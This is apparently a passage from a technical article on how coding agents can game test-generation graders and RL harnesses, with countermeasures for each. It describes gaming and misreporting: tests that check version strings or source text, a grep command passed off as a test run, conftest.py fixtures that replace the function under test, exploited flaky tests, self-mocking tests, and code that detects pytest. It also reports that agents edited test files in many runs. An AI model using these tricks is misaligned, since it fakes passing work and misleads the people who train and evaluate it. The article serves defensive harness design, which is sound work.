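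Disabling the network prevents the agent from reading online documentation or installing missing packages. The model can also still use any fixes it has memorized.

### Identifying the fixed version without testing it

Suppose the reference fix also changes the shop's version number from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3. Neither of these tests works out a delivery fee:

```python
import inspect
import shop

def test_version():
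    assert shop.__version__ != "1.4.2"

def test_old_line():
    source = inspect.getsource(shop.ship_fee)
    assert "total > 50" not in source
```

Both are F→P, as is a test that checks for a file added by the fix. To write the old-line test, an agent only has to guess that the developers would change the faulty line, whereas the earlier source-text test required guessing that they would write `>= 50`.

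The usual remedy is to run the test on a second correct fix, written differently. Here that could be `if total < 50: return 5` followed by `return 0`, with no change to the version number. It catches some of these tests but not all. The last column shows a second control, which rewrites the faulty condition as `50 < total` and so keeps the bug:

| Test | Base state | Reference fix | Second correct fix | Rewritten bug |
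|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-text | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Version | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Old-line | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Full | fails | passes | passes | fails |

The second fix exposes the source-text and version tests because they wrongly reject it. The old-line test accepts any program without the old line, so exposing it requires a program that lacks the line but is still wrong, such as the rewritten bug or a wrong candidate patch that changes the line. Banning tests that read files or version numbers would be cruder, because it would also rule out valid tests for bugs in how a program writes files or reports its version.

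Tao and colleagues run each test on up to eight candidate patches, so they have both controls whenever the patches include correct and wrong ones. But they give a reward of 0.2 to any F→P test, whatever its results on the patches. The version and old-line tests would probably get that 0.2, while a genuine attempt that fails to reproduce the bug gets nothing. On an issue that no rollout solves, the update would then favour cheating. The harness could withhold the 0.2 until a test passes on at least one correct patch and fails on at least one wrong one.

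Penalizing tests that reject correct fixes seems to help. When Mohsin and colleagues penalized individual assertions for doing this, the share of correct alternative fixes that the tests accepted rose from 78% to 84%. The penalty works only if the correct fixes differ from one another.

### Changing what the harness grades

An agent with a shell can edit anything in its own sandbox, including the program, the test settings and the existing tests. A harness can restrict what reaches the grader in several ways:

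| Restriction | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Clean checkout | Changes left behind in the agent's sandbox | Anything in the submitted patch |
| Test-only patch | Changes to the program | Changes to shared test set-up |
| Fixed run command | Commands that don't run the tests | Bad tests |

For every run, Tao and colleagues apply the agent's submission to a clean checkout of the base state in a separate sandbox, so edited packages and stray files don't carry over.

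Their instructions limit the patch to test changes, but these may include helper functions, data files and fixtures (set-up code that runs before a test). An agent could exploit this because *pytest* automatically loads `conftest.py`, and a fixture in that file could replace `ship_fee` before the test starts.

Accepting only new test functions would be too strict, because 28% of the developers' own test changes in SWT-bench modify existing functions and another 1% remove some. The harness could instead run the project's old tests with the agent's new set-up code and reject the submission if their results change.

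The command needs restricting too. If the harness ran whatever command the agent submitted and checked only whether it reported success, the agent could submit this:

```
grep -q ">= 50" shop.py
```

An agent could submit a test command that only searches the source file for `>= 50`. This command would fail on the base state and pass with the reference fix, without running a test. Tao and colleagues make the agent declare all its new tests, and their harness checks that the command selects each one by name. Scale Labs supplies a standardised run script that both the agent and the grader use, so the agent doesn't choose the command, but somebody has to prepare a working script for each repository.

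An agent that fixes bugs needs the reverse restriction. Mohsin and colleagues found that their untrained agent edited test files in 30.2% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified, and in 18.4% after imitation training. Many of these edits may have been harmless, since developers normally add a test along with a fix. Still, the test files may have changed by the time the harness uses them to grade the fix.

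In ExecCritic, the repair agent gets a reward of 0 if it makes a forbidden test edit, and every check uses the original test. The agent could still write source code that behaves differently when it detects pytest, and somebody would have to read the patch to notice that.

### Passing by luck

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Mündler and colleagues left 311 instances, 13.6% of the original set, out of SWT-bench. Two of the main reasons were flaky tests and a faulty set-up in Sphinx, where the test tool *tox* blocked external programs that the set-up needed. Developers had written and used the affected tests, so an agent's new tests are unlikely to be more reliable.

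A test that fails at random half the time has, as noted earlier, a 1/4 chance of looking F→P in single runs. If the harness requires three failures on the base state and three passes with the fix, the probability falls to (1/2)⁶ = 1/64. For a test that fails with probability f and a harness that runs it n times on each side, the formula is:

chance of looking F→P = (f × (1 − f))ⁿ

In training, this 1/4 chance compounds across rollouts. If all eight rollouts in a group submit such a test, the chance that at least one looks F→P is about 90% with single runs, and GRPO then reinforces that rollout. Running the test three times on each side reduces the chance to about 12%.

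Retries make a lucky F→P result more likely. If an agent can submit the random test up to five times, stopping once it fails on the base state, it will get that failure 97% of the time. The test then has an even chance of passing with the fix, so it looks F→P about 48% of the time. The harness can remove the advantage of retrying by rerunning the accepted test on the base state before scoring it.

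Six runs take three times as long as two, but only tests that look F→P the first time need the extra four. A bigger limitation is that the formula holds only if the runs are independent. If a server is down for ten minutes, all three runs on the base state may fail, and all three runs with the fix may pass once the server is back. Alternating between the two versions would make this much less likely.

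### Mocks that replace the code under test

A mock is a stand-in for part of a program that returns whatever the test tells it to. Developers use mocks for good reasons, such as testing a checkout without charging a real credit card. But a test can also mock the function it is supposed to check:

```python
from unittest.mock import patch
import shop

def test_mocked():
    with patch("shop.ship_fee", return_value=0):
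        assert shop.ship_fee(50) == 0
```

The test looks like a check of the customer's bug, but it always passes because it only checks the mock. The rewards based on running code handle this case well because the test isn't fail-to-pass, runs no lines of `ship_fee`, kills no mutants, and still passes when the harness removes the function's body.

Suppose a function `checkout` adds the delivery fee to the price, and a test of `checkout` mocks `ship_fee` to return 5. The test can cover all of `checkout` and kill mutants in it no matter what the real `ship_fee` returns. To catch this, the harness has to check that the real `ship_fee` runs, which it can do only if the task makes clear that `ship_fee` needs testing too.

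In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26% of non-agent commits.

Part of this gap comes from differences between projects. Within repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the typical shares were 36% for agents and 28% for others, which the researchers classify as a small effect. Within those with 10 to 49 agent commits, the shares were 27% and 24%, a negligible difference. The method also counts any new name containing a word like "mock", "stub" or "fake". It can't show whether a mock was excessive or replaced the code under test, so the title's question remains open.

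Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, studied the quality of mocks. They took 165 sets of tests from Java and Python projects, removed the mocking code, and had six language models and three coding agents fill it in. The agents' tests ran successfully more often than the plain models' tests, especially in Java, but their mocks weren't consistently closer to the reference versions or better at catching faults. When the agents had more time, somewhat more of their tests ran, but their mocks were no more faithful. An agent that revises its mocks until the tests pass is probably getting feedback on whether the tests run rather than on whether the mocks are faithful.

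Banning mocks would also lose some good tests. In one of Ning and colleagues' examples, a payment function should retry only if the bank's service times out. The mock bank times out on the first call and accepts the payment on the second. A faulty version of the function then calls the bank a third time but still correctly reports that the payment succeeded, so an assertion about the final result misses the fault. An assertion that the function called the bank exactly twice catches it.

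### When the run itself breaks

Sometimes the harness can't get a valid result, perhaps because a package is missing or the sandbox has crashed. It can score the error as a failed test or exclude the rollout from training.

Tao and colleagues classify errors by their cause. In one of their Django runs, the first attempted fix sent Django into endless recursion, and they counted the resulting crash as a test failure because the patch had caused it. In a separate check with the reference fix, the generated test passed, but a later cleanup step reported an error. A harness that used only the final status would have recorded that as a failure too.

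During training, their harness gives a submission a reward of 0 if an error occurs on the base state or with the reference fix. If an error occurs on any candidate patch, the harness excludes the whole rollout by setting its advantage to zero and leaving its reward out of the group's mean.

If the harness scored errors on candidate patches as failures, a test would get credit for rejecting a wrong patch when the sandbox had only run out of memory. The same error on a correct patch would make a good test look too strict. Random errors would mostly add noise, but an agent can affect how often errors happen, for example by writing tests that use a lot of memory. Training would then reward those tests whenever most of the patches were wrong. Mohsin and colleagues avoid this by not counting errors as detections.

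Excluding the rollout avoids both mistakes but removes the penalty for a bad test. Suppose four rollouts in a group earn 1 and four earn 0. Under Tao and colleagues' version of GRPO, each failure gets an advantage of −0.5. If one of the failed rollouts had instead caused an error on a candidate patch, its advantage would have been 0. The update would neither directly encourage tests that cause errors nor discourage them.

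Timeouts are especially awkward because Tao and colleagues treat them as errors. If a wrong patch makes the program run forever and a good test exposes this, the run times out and the agent gets no credit for the whole rollout. If the issue itself is that the program hangs, a simple test times out on the base state and earns 0. The agent can avoid this by giving the test its own, shorter time limit, so that it fails before the harness stops it.

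After an error, the harness could help identify the cause with a control run, using a test known to work on the same patch in the same sandbox. If that test also breaks, the agent's test probably isn't the cause, and excluding the rollout is fair. If the control test runs normally, the harness could repeat the agent's test and score a second error as 0. Trainers should also track the share of excluded rollouts, because a steady rise could mean that the agent is learning to write tests that break the run.
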